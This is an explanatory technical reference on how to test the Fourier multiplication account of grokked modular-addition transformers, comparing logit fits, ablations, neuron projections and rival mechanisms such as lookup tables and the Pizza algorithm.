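# Validating the Fourier multiplication algorithm in grokked modular-addition transformers

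## Modular addition, the trained network and the proposed formula

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number P, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. With P = 113, 60 + 70 makes 17, because 130 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. Small neural networks can learn this operation from examples, which makes them convenient to study in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's output by the computation its weights carry out.

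Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known explanation of such a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and claimed that it adds modulo 113 using trigonometry. On their account, the network turns each number into angles, adds the angles, and scores every candidate answer by how well its own angles match the sum. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) had posted an earlier version of the work online as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. In a later review of that post, Nanda wrote that its main value was in proving that such reverse engineering is possible. He added that the team did not fully understand some details of even this small model.

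Unusually, anyone checking the claim can run the network on every possible input, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add.

### Grokking

The experiments go back to *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained networks on some cells of an operation's table and had them fill in the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks 61 as the neighbour of 60. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo a prime p are therefore indistinguishable to a network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. Any circle or number line found inside a trained network must come from the pattern of the answers.

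The networks often became accurate on unseen cells very late in training. In one run on division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training, the network came close to perfect accuracy on the training cells in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do so on the unseen cells. This delay is called grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving on vacation.

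That first paper already contained a hint of the later formula. In its plot of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, lines joining each number to the one eight higher form a ring.

Researchers are still studying what determines the length of the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) traces it, in a deliberately simple model, to the interaction of initialisation, signal strength, regularisation and the number of samples relative to the problem's dimension.

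### The mainline network

Nanda and colleagues trained many networks and studied one, which they call the mainline model, in the most detail. It has a single layer, takes the three tokens "a", "b" and "=" as input, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign.

1. The embedding matrix W_E turns each number into a vector of 128 values. Since every number has its own column in the matrix, this step is a lookup table.
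2. Four attention heads, each 32 values wide, bring information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=". Each head mixes the two positions in a proportion that depends on a and b.
3. A block of 512 neurons (the MLP) processes the result. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative, a rule known as ReLU.
4. Two further matrices turn the 512 neuron activations into 113 scores, one for each candidate answer c.

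The model has no LayerNorm, a rescaling step found in most transformers, so everything after the neurons is plain matrix multiplication. The last two matrices can therefore be combined into one, the neuron-logit map W_L, which has 113 rows and 512 columns.

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of all pairs, about 3,830 sums, and kept the rest for testing. They ran the optimiser AdamW for 40,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, and each epoch was one update on the whole training set. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each update, so a weight stays away from zero only if it helps lower the loss. In all five runs, each from a different random starting point, accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until it climbed to nearly 100% at around 10,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three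 phases, which they call memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

### Scores, loss and two ways of measuring agreement

The 113 output scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(c) = exp(logit(c)) / Σ exp(logit(j)), summed over all 113 candidates j.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The cross-entropy loss for one sum is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct answer, and the network's loss is the average over many sums. A network that gives all candidates the same probability has a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73. A higher loss is worse than guessing and means that the network assigns high probability to wrong answers. The mainline network ended with a test loss of about 2.4 · 10⁻⁷, so it typically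 assigns the correct answer a probability of about 0.9999998.

Percentage changes can mislead when the loss is this small. Transformers contain skip connections, which carry a vector past a block and add it to the block's output. The definition of W_L above ignores the skip connection around the neurons, and Nanda and colleagues used an ablation to test whether this was justified. An ablation removes part of a network, or replaces its value with an average or a value computed from a formula, to see what changes. Removing the skip connection raised the loss to 9.12 · 10⁻⁷, almost four times its former value, but did not change accuracy. They judged the damage negligible because the loss had started so low. Setting the output of the attention heads to zero instead raised the loss to 24.3.

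The other common measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Take some quantity inside the network, say the activation of one neuron on all 12,769 pairs, and a formula that is supposed to reproduce it. Then

FVE = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the formula) / (sum of squared deviations of the quantity from its mean).

A perfect formula has an FVE of 1, and a formula that always predicts the mean has an FVE of 0. Even at an FVE of 95%, the root-mean-square error is about 22% of the quantity's standard deviation, because the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22. The FVE also doesn't measure where the errors fall, so they may have no effect on the answer or may occur in the few places that determine it.

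### Waves over the numbers modulo 113

The proposed formula consists of waves, and the tool for finding waves is the discrete Fourier transform. Take any list of 113 values, one for each number x from 0 to 112. The transform rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a constant, 56 cosines cos(w_k x) and 56 sines sin(w_k x), where

w_k = 2πk/113 and k runs from 1 to 56.

The frequency k is the number of full turns the wave makes as x goes once through all 113 numbers. Frequencies above 56 are redundant, as *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) notes for the general case, because on whole numbers the cosine for 113 − k equals the cosine for k, and the sine only changes sign. That leaves one constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines, which makes 113 waves for 113 values, so the transform loses no information.

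Most quantities inside the network depend on both a and b, so each forms a square table of 12,769 values. The transform writes this table as a weighted sum of 12,769 products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Any table can be expanded this way, even one of random numbers, and Nanda and Lieberum stress that the expansion is only a change of basis. It becomes informative when a few terms have nearly all the weight, because in a network with no special relation to waves the weight would be spread over all of them.

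Later work has found the same concentration in other networks. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which uses addition modulo 97, five frequencies hold 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding and about 75% in the embeddings of two networks without attention. These numbers come from one training run per architecture, and one of the transformer's five "frequencies" is k = 0, the constant. They also describe only the embedding, and networks that store their inputs as waves can still differ in what they compute from them.

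### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the mechanism Fourier multiplication, and later authors often call it the Clock. It uses a few key frequencies. In the mainline network these are k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the team identified from the trained network's weights. The algorithm has three steps for each key frequency.

The embedding maps a to the pair cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), and b to the pair cos(w_k b), sin(w_k b). Each pair is a point on a circle, at the angle w_k a or w_k b. This step is easy even without a built-in sine function, because a lookup table with 113 entries can hold any 113 values.

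**Adding the angles.** Write u for the angle w_k a and v for the angle w_k b. The attention heads and the neurons compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle u + v, which equals w_k(a+b), according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

Here lies the real difficulty. The right-hand sides multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and matrices only add and rescale. Attention offers one way out, since each head multiplies its mixing proportions by the content that it moves. The ReLU neurons offer another, which Nanda and Lieberum had not expected. They found that ReLU(0.5 + cos u + cos v) is roughly

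0.71 + 0.695 cos u + 0.695 cos v + 0.43 cos u cos v,

so a bent line produces an approximate product as a by-product. The unwanted terms have to cancel when later weights combine many neurons.

**Reading off the answer.** For every candidate c the network computes

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c).

For a given candidate, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers. They can therefore sit in the matrix W_L as ordinary weights, and the step needs no further multiplication of variables. The same matrix adds up the results for the different frequencies, which gives the formula for the output:

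logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), summed over the key frequencies,

with a positive weight α_k for each.

Take the earlier sum, 60 + 70, with k = 14. Since 14 × 60 = 840 = 7 × 113 + 49, the number 60 sits at 49/113 of a turn, or 156.1 degrees. In the same way, 70 sits at 76/113 of a turn, or 242.1 degrees. The identities give cos(w_14(a+b)) = (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, the sum of the two angles less a full turn. The candidate 17 sits at 12/113 of a turn, also 38.2 degrees, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The calculation never has to subtract 113 because a circle returns to its start after a full turn.

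### Why one frequency is not enough

The frequency 14 alone could in principle identify the correct answer, but only by a small margin. Let x = a+b−c be the difference between the correct answer and a candidate c. Because 113 is prime, 14x is a multiple of 113 only if x is, so the cosine reaches 1 only at the correct answer. But in the example, the wrong answer c = 9 gives x = 8, and 14 × 8 = 112 is just one less than 113, so the cosine is 0.998. Every other single frequency has the same weakness at some other x.

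Nanda and colleagues use interference to explain why the network uses several frequencies. All the waves peak together at x = 0, and elsewhere their values tend to differ. The table gives the values of the five cosines at three distances, calculated for this reference from the definition of w_k.

| k | x = 0 | x = 8 | x = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
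| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At x = 8, the cosines for frequencies 14 and 35 nearly cancel, and the total drops to 1.4. At x = 16, the cosines for frequencies 14, 35 and 42 are all high, and it is mainly the negative cosine for frequency 52 that lowers the total. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for that cosine, which appears to be a slip, since the definition gives −0.65.) A search through all the distances shows that x = 16 and its mirror image x = 97 are the strongest wrong answers. With equal weights on the five waves, the correct answer is ahead by 2.41, compared with 0.0015 for one wave.

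The difference matters a great deal because weight decay penalizes large weights. To reach the mainline network's test loss of 2.4 · 10⁻⁷, five equally weighted cosines would each need a factor α of just under 7, while a single cosine would need a factor of about 10,300. Both figures were calculated for this reference and assume that the formula holds exactly. In the real network, the five weights are unequal.

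More frequencies sharpen the peak further. If all 56 have equal weight, the sum is 56 at the correct answer and −0.5 at every other answer. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* calls such a sum of cosines a "modular delta function" in its discussion of a network whose neurons square their inputs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found all 11 possible frequencies among the neurons, with one frequency per neuron. Because they trained on the complete table, their networks had no unseen sums to generalise to. The result therefore does not contradict the five frequencies of the mainline network, but it does show that the task alone does not determine how many frequencies a network uses.

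### What the formula claims

The algorithm describes a trained network but does not explain why training produces it. He and colleagues propose that in two-layer networks, several frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the one that starts with the largest magnitude and the best-aligned phase comes to dominate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis breaks the weights into Fourier components from the outset and so presupposes that waves are the relevant units. It also makes the more general point that waves can represent modular addition without training having to find them. Knowing that the formula solves the task therefore does not show whether a given network uses it.

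The claim covers both the network's output and how the network computes it. The sum of cosines gives the score each candidate gets for each pair. The three steps also specify which intermediate quantities the network computes, and in which of its parts. The claim could be right about the output but wrong about the computation. For instance, a rival mechanism called the Pizza algorithm starts from the same circles but averages the two points where the Clock multiplies.

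Every formula whose highest score falls on c = a+b gives the same answers as a network that adds correctly, so a formula's correct answers are weak evidence that the network uses it. A formula may even match the logits closely, with a high FVE, and still describe something the network does not do. Nanda and colleagues supported their formula with fits, ablations and measurements during training, and others have since added more tests. Which of these checks could have detected a formula that merely correlates with what the network does?

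## What a wrong formula would look like

A check supports the Fourier formula only if some other account of the network would have failed it, so it helps to name the other accounts before looking at any results. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes standards for mechanistic interpretability, likewise requires a valid explanation to yield testable predictions. It also requires the explanation to trace a step-by-step causal chain from the input to the behaviour, which a statistical correlation does not do. A formula for the logits could yield testable predictions without tracing that chain.

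### Four separate claims

Fourier multiplication, which Nanda and colleagues present as a single algorithm, combines four claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

1. The logits have the form Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)).
2. Only a few frequencies matter. In the mainline network there are five.
3. The neurons carry cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)), meaning that a fixed weighted sum of their activations gives each of these values.
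4. The network computes these values by multiplying sines and cosines of a and b.

Claims 1 and 2 are about the model's output, while claims 3 and 4 are about its internal computation. A lookup table containing the formula's scores for all 12,769 input pairs would satisfy claims 1 and 2 perfectly without multiplying any sines or cosines.

### Why the cosine form alone is weak evidence

Claim 1 constrains a network very little if all 56 frequencies are available, even though its equation makes it look like the most specific of the four claims.

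Suppose that the logits depend on a, b and c only through the difference x = a+b−c. They then amount to a list of 113 values, f(0) to f(112). Suppose also that the list is symmetric, so that a candidate 8 above the right answer scores the same as a candidate 8 below it. The Fourier transform writes f as a constant plus 56 cosines and 56 sines. A sine changes sign when x becomes −x and f does not, so the contributions of x and −x to every sine coefficient cancel. Only the cosines remain:

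f(x) = α_0 + Σ α_k cos(w_k x), with k running from 1 to 56.

This equation holds exactly for every symmetric list. Such a list has 57 free values, one for x = 0 and one for each of the 56 pairs x and 113 − x, and the right-hand side has 57 adjustable numbers. The constant α_0 adds the same amount to every candidate's logit, so it doesn't change the softmax output.

The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes its logits. For example, a lookup table could assign a logit of 10 to the right answer, 3 to each of its two neighbours and 0 to every other candidate. These logits have the cosine form, with α_k = (2/113)(10 + 6 cos w_k), and the weights are all positive, as the algorithm also requires.

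Claim 1 excludes networks whose logits differ between pairs with the same sum, as they do in the Pizza algorithm, where the logits also depend on a − b. If a network's logits depend only on a+b−c, 113 numbers describe all 113 × 113 × 113 of them, about 1.44 million. Nanda and colleagues call it surprising that five cosines reproduce so many logits well, but dependence on a+b−c alone would account for most of that reduction. The further reduction from 56 cosines to five is the part that needs evidence.

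### Nothing in the task requires few frequencies

Other networks besides those of He and colleagues also use every frequency to add. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves this for a family of small networks that maximise the margin, the difference between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one. In these networks, the correct answer's logit exceeds every wrong answer's by the same amount on every input, which is possible only if each frequency has at least one neuron devoted to it.

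*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the analysis to sums of more than two numbers and compares it with a network of 2,944 neurons trained to add four numbers modulo 47. The neurons covered all 23 possible frequencies, and each neuron concentrated on one.

Claim 2 is therefore an empirical claim about a particular trained network. These results also suggest an alternative to it, because a lookup table of correct answers would put the right answer ahead of every wrong one by the same amount.

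### The dense table

A hypothetical network, called the dense table here, has a logit of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other candidate. The figures below were calculated for this reference, with P = 113.

The dense table is symmetric in x, so it has the cosine form:

f(x) = 1/113 + (2/113) Σ cos(w_k x), with k running from 1 to 56.

The 56 cosines add up to 56 at x = 0 and to −0.5 elsewhere, so the identity gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same identity for any prime modulus and adds that a network need not implement it literally.

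All 56 weights are equal, so each frequency explains 1/56 of the variance and any five explain 5/56, or 8.9%. A five-cosine fit would therefore be enough to rule out this rival formula. Two further tests keep only the mainline network's five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) or remove only those five.

| Version of the dense table | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
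| Complete | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Only the five frequencies kept | 0.088 | 0.046 | 100% |
| The five frequencies removed | 0.91 | at most 0.09 | 100% |

The values in the middle row are 2/113 times the sums of the five cosines found earlier, which are 5 for the right answer and 2.59 for the strongest wrong one. In the last row, the right answer loses 10/113. A wrong answer can gain at most 10/113, because five cosines cannot add up to less than −5.

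The dense table and a network that uses only the five frequencies would both get every sum right when only those frequencies are kept, so that test cannot distinguish them. Removing the five frequencies can, because a network made of five cosines would have nothing left and would score all candidates equally, while the dense table would still get every sum right. Nanda and colleagues report that removal reduces their network's performance to chance, which is incompatible with the dense table.

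The loss is more sensitive than accuracy. To match the mainline network's loss of 2.4 · 10⁻⁷, the dense table would need a right-answer logit of about 20 instead of 1. Keeping only the five frequencies would then raise its loss to about 3.1, because the right answer's lead of 0.85 is small when there are 112 wrong answers. Removing those five frequencies instead would raise the loss only to about 1.7 · 10⁻⁶.

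### Memorised training pairs

A cruder alternative is to memorize the training set. Suppose a network gives the right answer a logit of 1 on the 30% of pairs it was trained on, and every other logit is 0. Its accuracy on unseen pairs is no better than guessing, so an ordinary test would detect the failure.

The best five-cosine fit to this network explains only 2.7% of the variance. Yet the fitted formula gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% that the network cannot solve (both results were again calculated for this reference). The formula gets those pairs right because the fitting uses one weight per frequency for all pairs, which applies what the network stored about the training pairs to the unseen ones.

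Something comparable happens with trained networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies ReLU networks without attention, some of them trained on data with so many wrong labels that they never generalised. Idealised models built from the phases of the waves in these networks' weights reached 95.8% accuracy, while the networks themselves reached 0.40%. The paper concludes that a rough form of the algorithm was already present. That may well be right, since the weights did contain the phases, but a validator who looked only at the idealised models would have badly misjudged what the networks could do.

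Removing the five fitted cosines hardly affects the memorising network. On its training pairs, the right answer still scores 0.97, and any other answer scores at most 0.03. Nanda and colleagues rely on this contrast when they measure the effect of removal on the training data. They expect a memorised solution to be spread over many frequencies, so that removing a few does little damage.

### What the logits cannot decide

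Accuracy, loss, the FVE of a cosine fit to the logits, and the loss after keeping or removing frequencies in the logits depend only on the network's logits for all input pairs. Two networks with identical logits therefore get identical values on every such measure, even if one multiplies sines and cosines and the other looks up stored rows.

Removing frequencies from the logits is called an ablation, but it changes the logits after the network has computed them, so it doesn't interfere with any internal step. Repeating the measurement throughout training doesn't help either, because two networks that work differently inside could have the same logits at every checkpoint. Measurements of the logits can support claims 1 and 2, but by themselves they cannot show whether the neurons carry the waves or whether the network multiplies to obtain them.

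For claim 3, knowledge of the architecture closes much of the gap. If the logits have the five-cosine form exactly, multiplying each one by cos(w_k c) and adding over all candidates gives

Σ cos(w_k c) · logit(c) = (113/2) α_k cos(w_k(a+b)).

In the mainline network, the logits are, to a good approximation, weighted sums of neuron activations. The left-hand side is then also a weighted sum of neuron activations, so the neurons must carry cos(w_k(a+b)), and the same argument applies to the sine. This step assumes that the information reaches the output through the neurons and not through the skip connection around them. That can't be established from the logits alone, but Nanda and colleagues checked it with an ablation inside the network.

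Finding these particular weighted sums among the neurons therefore largely repeats the logit fit measurement. It provides no evidence for claim 4, because the derivation holds regardless of how the network computes the neurons' values.

### The same formula by another route

The remaining possibility is that the formula correctly describes the network's output, but the network computes that output in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found trained networks that come close to this because they use the Pizza algorithm. Two-layer networks take a majority vote among neurons in the Fourier domain, according to He and colleagues.

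Whether two mechanisms count as rivals depends partly on the level at which they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines a Clock network and a Pizza network and argues that both carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. The paper accepts that the two networks differ at a lower level. Claim 4 is about that lower level because it names multiplication.

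A related task, combining two permutations of five or six objects, shows how easily evidence from the output can fit two mechanisms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that small networks represent each permutation as a matrix, multiply the matrices and score each candidate answer by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For addition modulo 113, where the matrices are rotations, this method gives 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is the Fourier formula.

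In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the networks sort permutations into classes, for example by which object ends up in which position, and score a candidate by the number of classes it shares with the correct result. They proved that such scores also correlate with the traces. The correlation between logits and traces, which Chughtai and colleagues had offered as evidence for matrix multiplication, therefore fits both explanations. Stander and colleagues judged that the ablation results also fit both, although they did not repeat every ablation. When they looked for matrix multiplication in the neurons, they found only the trivial case of multiplying signs.

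Their own evidence comes from inside the network. The inputs to most neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each class. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the average loss over 128 networks fell from 1.97 · 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 · 10⁻¹³. Under their account, the absolute value should help each neuron detect class membership more cleanly. They see no reason to expect such an improvement if the network multiplies matrices.

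Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on exclusive-or, a function of two binary inputs, and searched exhaustively for explanations. Many different parts of the network reproduced its output without error. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing internal values and comparing the effects with each algorithm's predictions, and both matched perfectly. The problem may be less severe for modular addition, because exclusive-or has only four possible inputs and so gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. Still, an internal check can only rule out explanations that predict a different result from the one observed.

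*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey in which Miller and colleagues found that ablation scores can change a great deal with seemingly insignificant choices in the method.

The table shows which checks would distinguish each rival from a network that uses the five frequencies in the way Nanda and colleagues describe.

| Rival | Accuracy on unseen sums | Five-cosine fit to the logits | Accuracy with only five frequencies kept | Accuracy with the five removed | Checks inside the network |
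|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training pairs | Yes | Yes (FVE 2.7%) | No | Yes, on training pairs | Yes |
| Dense table | No | Yes (FVE 8.9%) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same formula by another route | No | No | No | No | Only if the two routes predict different results |

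## Finding the frequencies and fitting the formula

Fitting the formula Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)) requires first choosing its frequencies. They have to come from the trained network, because no frequency suits modular addition better than the others. If a + b = c modulo 113, the equation still holds after multiplying all three numbers by a constant such as 2, and the same multiplication turns each frequency into a different one.

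### Reading the frequencies off the weights

Nanda and colleagues looked for the frequencies at both the input and output of the mainline network. At the input, each of the 128 rows of the embedding matrix W_E is a list of 113 values, one for each number. They took the Fourier transform of every row and combined the results into one magnitude per frequency. Six of the 56 frequencies had magnitudes clearly above zero.

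At the output end, each of the 512 columns of the neuron-logit map W_L has 113 values, one for each candidate answer. The same procedure left five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), all of which are among the six in the embedding. Later parts of the network do not significantly use the sixth.

This agreement between input and output didn't have to occur. Squaring a cosine doubles its frequency, so a network could embed its inputs at one frequency and produce its output at another. A lookup table could work with embeddings that contain no waves. If five frequencies were drawn at random from 56, the chance that all five were among a given six would be about 1 in 640,000 (calculated for this reference).

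The unused sixth frequency shows that a frequency can appear in the embedding without contributing to the answer. W_L is therefore better for identifying the frequencies the network uses. For their other networks, Nanda and colleagues used W_L alone and chose the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients", but they give no numerical cutoff.

They also took the Fourier transform of the logits over a and b. Twenty products of waves had a significant magnitude, four for each key frequency: cosine times cosine, sine times sine and the two mixed products. This confirms the frequencies but not the formula, because the same four products can combine into waves in either a − b or a + b.

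### Fitting the logits

Once the five frequencies are fixed, the formula has five unknowns, the weights α_k. Nanda and colleagues chose them by ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared error over all 113³ logits. The fitted formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When they replaced the network's logits with the formula's scores, the test loss fell from 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 · 10⁻⁸.

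The choice of frequencies alone could not have produced the 95%. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, but if the 1.44 million logits were random numbers, even the best choice would explain less than 0.01% of their variance, according to a calculation for this reference. The dense table would explain only 8.9%. A high FVE with so few weights is therefore evidence about the output.

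The lower loss is much weaker evidence. The fitted formula gives every pair the same profile of scores around its correct answer, and this profile is essentially the average of the network's profiles over all pairs. The loss on a pair is a convex function of its profile, so the loss of the average profile can't exceed the average of the individual losses.

Suppose two pairs each have one serious wrong answer, and the correct answer leads by 14 on one pair and by 18 on the other. The two losses are about 8.3 · 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 · 10⁻⁸, which average 4.2 · 10⁻⁷. A lead of 16 on both pairs would give a loss of only 1.1 · 10⁻⁷. Averaging the leads removes the small ones that dominate the loss, whether or not the formula describes the network. Only the formula's omission of the other 51 frequencies could have raised the loss.

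An idealised network analysed by He and colleagues shows how misleading the improvement can be. Its neurons square their inputs and use every frequency equally. He and colleagues proved that the network gives its highest score to the correct answer, a + b, but also has false peaks at 2a and 2b. When a and b differ, the correct answer scores 2 in suitable units, each false peak scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

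For this network, the best fit with all 56 cosines explains only two-thirds of the variance, because a function of a+b−c can't follow peaks whose distance from the correct answer depends on a − b. Yet replacing the logits with the fitted formula would remove the false peaks and double the lead of the correct answer, which lowers the loss. (The fit and its effect were calculated for this reference.)

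### The projections of the neurons

Nanda and colleagues present a second set of fits as evidence about the neurons. It starts from the finding that W_L is nearly a sum of ten simple pieces:

W_L ≈ Σ [cos(w_k c) u_k + sin(w_k c) v_k], summed over the five key frequencies.

Here u_k and v_k are lists of 512 weights, one per neuron. The difference between W_L and this sum has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below 0.55% of the norm of W_L.

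Multiplying the neuron activations by the weights in u_k and adding up the results gives one number, called a projection, for each pair (a, b). If the algorithm is right, the projection on u_k should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)), and the projection on v_k should be a multiple of sin(w_k(a+b)). For example, the reading notes *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model* explain that the activations for 8 + 0 should have the same projection as those for 4 + 4. Nanda and colleagues found a close match for all ten projections.

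| k | Multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)) | FVE | Multiple of sin(w_k(a+b)) | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.1 | 93.2% | 44.1 | 93.5% |
| 35 | 42.2 | 96.8% | 41.8 | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | 97.0% | 44.5 | 97.0% |
| 42 | 66.6 | 96.4% | 67.8 | 96.4% |
| 52 | 63.0 | 97.4% | 64.5 | 98.2% |

The table simplifies each projection slightly. In the cosine projection for k = 52, the coefficient is 60.5 for the product of the two cosines and −65.5 for the product of the two sines, but the addition formula requires coefficients of equal size. The difference adds a small term, −2.5 cos(w_52(a−b)), which accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance. Most of the missing 2.6% must therefore come from other products of waves, which Nanda and colleagues don't list.

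### Why the projections repeat the logit fit

The ten projections look like independent support from inside the network. But logits that follow the formula exactly already determine them, as shown earlier, and the definition of u_k extends this to logits of any form. The Fourier transform defines u_k as a weighted sum of the rows of W_L:

u_k = (2/113) Σ cos(w_k c) · (row c of W_L), summed over all candidates c.

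Write N(a,b) for the list of 512 activations. Apart from the skip connection, the product of row c with N(a,b) is the logit for c, so

u_k · N(a,b) = (2/113) Σ cos(w_k c) · logit(a,b,c).

This equation and its sine version hold for any matrix W_L, sparse or not. A good logit fit therefore forces the important projections to match.

The two kinds of FVE are tied together as well. Let s_k be the share of the logits' variance at frequency k, measured over the candidates c. Let F_k be the FVE of the two projections at that frequency when both use the same weight α_k. Because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of candidates,

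FVE of the logits = Σ s_k F_k, summed over the key frequencies.

The published numbers support this. Averaging the FVEs in the table, weighted by each projection's variance, gives 96.5%, close to the 95% for the logit fit. Rounding and the neglected skip connection could explain the difference.

The coefficients agree too, once they are on the same scale. If Nanda and colleagues scaled the waves over c to unit length, each coefficient in the table is α_k times √(113/2), or about 7.5. Dividing by this factor gives weights of 5.9, 5.6, 5.9, 8.9 and 8.5 for the five frequencies in order. A formula with these weights has a loss of about 9 · 10⁻⁸. That is about twice the 4.7 · 10⁻⁸ measured for the fitted formula, a gap that a 4% increase in all the weights would close. (These comparisons were calculated for this reference.)

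The table of projections breaks the logit fit down by frequency, which helps to find a frequency that fits badly, but it doesn't test a further step of the algorithm. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* similarly notes that the projections show the sum a + b is present by the end of the network, which the network's accuracy already implied, but don't show how the network computes it.

### What the sparsity of W_L adds

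The approximation of W_L does contain new information. A residual of 0.55% means the ten pieces account for at least 99.997% of the matrix's sum of squared entries. In a random matrix, ten directions out of 113 would account for about 8.8%, and choosing the best five frequencies after seeing the matrix would raise that only to about 10%, according to a calculation made for this report.

A good logit fit doesn't guarantee such a sparse matrix, because W_L could contain many other frequencies whose contributions cancel for the activations that occur. In the mainline network, W_L contains almost no other frequencies, so any ordinary pattern of activations, even one that no input produces, would yield logits made almost entirely of the five frequencies.

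The sparsity also simplifies the rest of the problem, because the 512 neurons influence the answer almost entirely through ten numbers for each input pair. An explanation of the network has to account for those numbers and can largely ignore whatever else the neurons carry.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) measured sparsity neuron by neuron in another network with 512 neurons. For most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 98% of the variance in the weights from that neuron to the logits. A network can thus use several frequencies overall while most of its neurons each write almost entirely to one.

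A network that uses few frequencies can still use many neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed how strongly each neuron's weights responded to the training signal. The effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, and they found the same kind of Fourier computation in both cases.

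### Other seeds

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed from the mainline network only in their random starting point. One used three key frequencies and the others used four, and no two networks had the same set. The FVEs of the projections ranged from 92.7% to 99.3%.

In one of these networks, the projections at k = 40 had unequal coefficients, 98.2 for the cosine and 81.3 for the sine, but the formula has only one weight per frequency. The two terms sum to 89.75 cos(w_40(a+b−c)) + 8.45 cos(w_40(a+b+c)), and the second wave is not part of the algorithm. It accounts for only about 0.9% of their combined variance. Fitting each projection separately does not reveal the mismatch at all, whereas a logit fit includes it in the error.

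### Other settings

They also varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers. In other runs, they replaced weight decay with dropout, which sets each neuron to zero with a given probability during training. The table summarises the 27 networks for which they report fits.

| Setting | Networks | Key frequencies | Logit FVE | Average projection FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60, 70 or 90% of pairs for training | 5 | 3–5 | 91.2–99.0% | 83.3–98.9% |
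| 80% of pairs for training | 1 | 2 | 63.9% | 94.1% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% | 71.9–95.2% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% | 90.2–98.3% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% | 94.7–98.1% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% | 85.6–88.9% |
| Dropout 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% | 65.0–71.4% |

The formula fits the networks with P = 109 about as well as it fits the mainline network. It fits the networks trained on 60%, 70% or 90% of the pairs about as well too, even though they generalised immediately instead of grokking, so its fit doesn't depend on a delay in generalisation.

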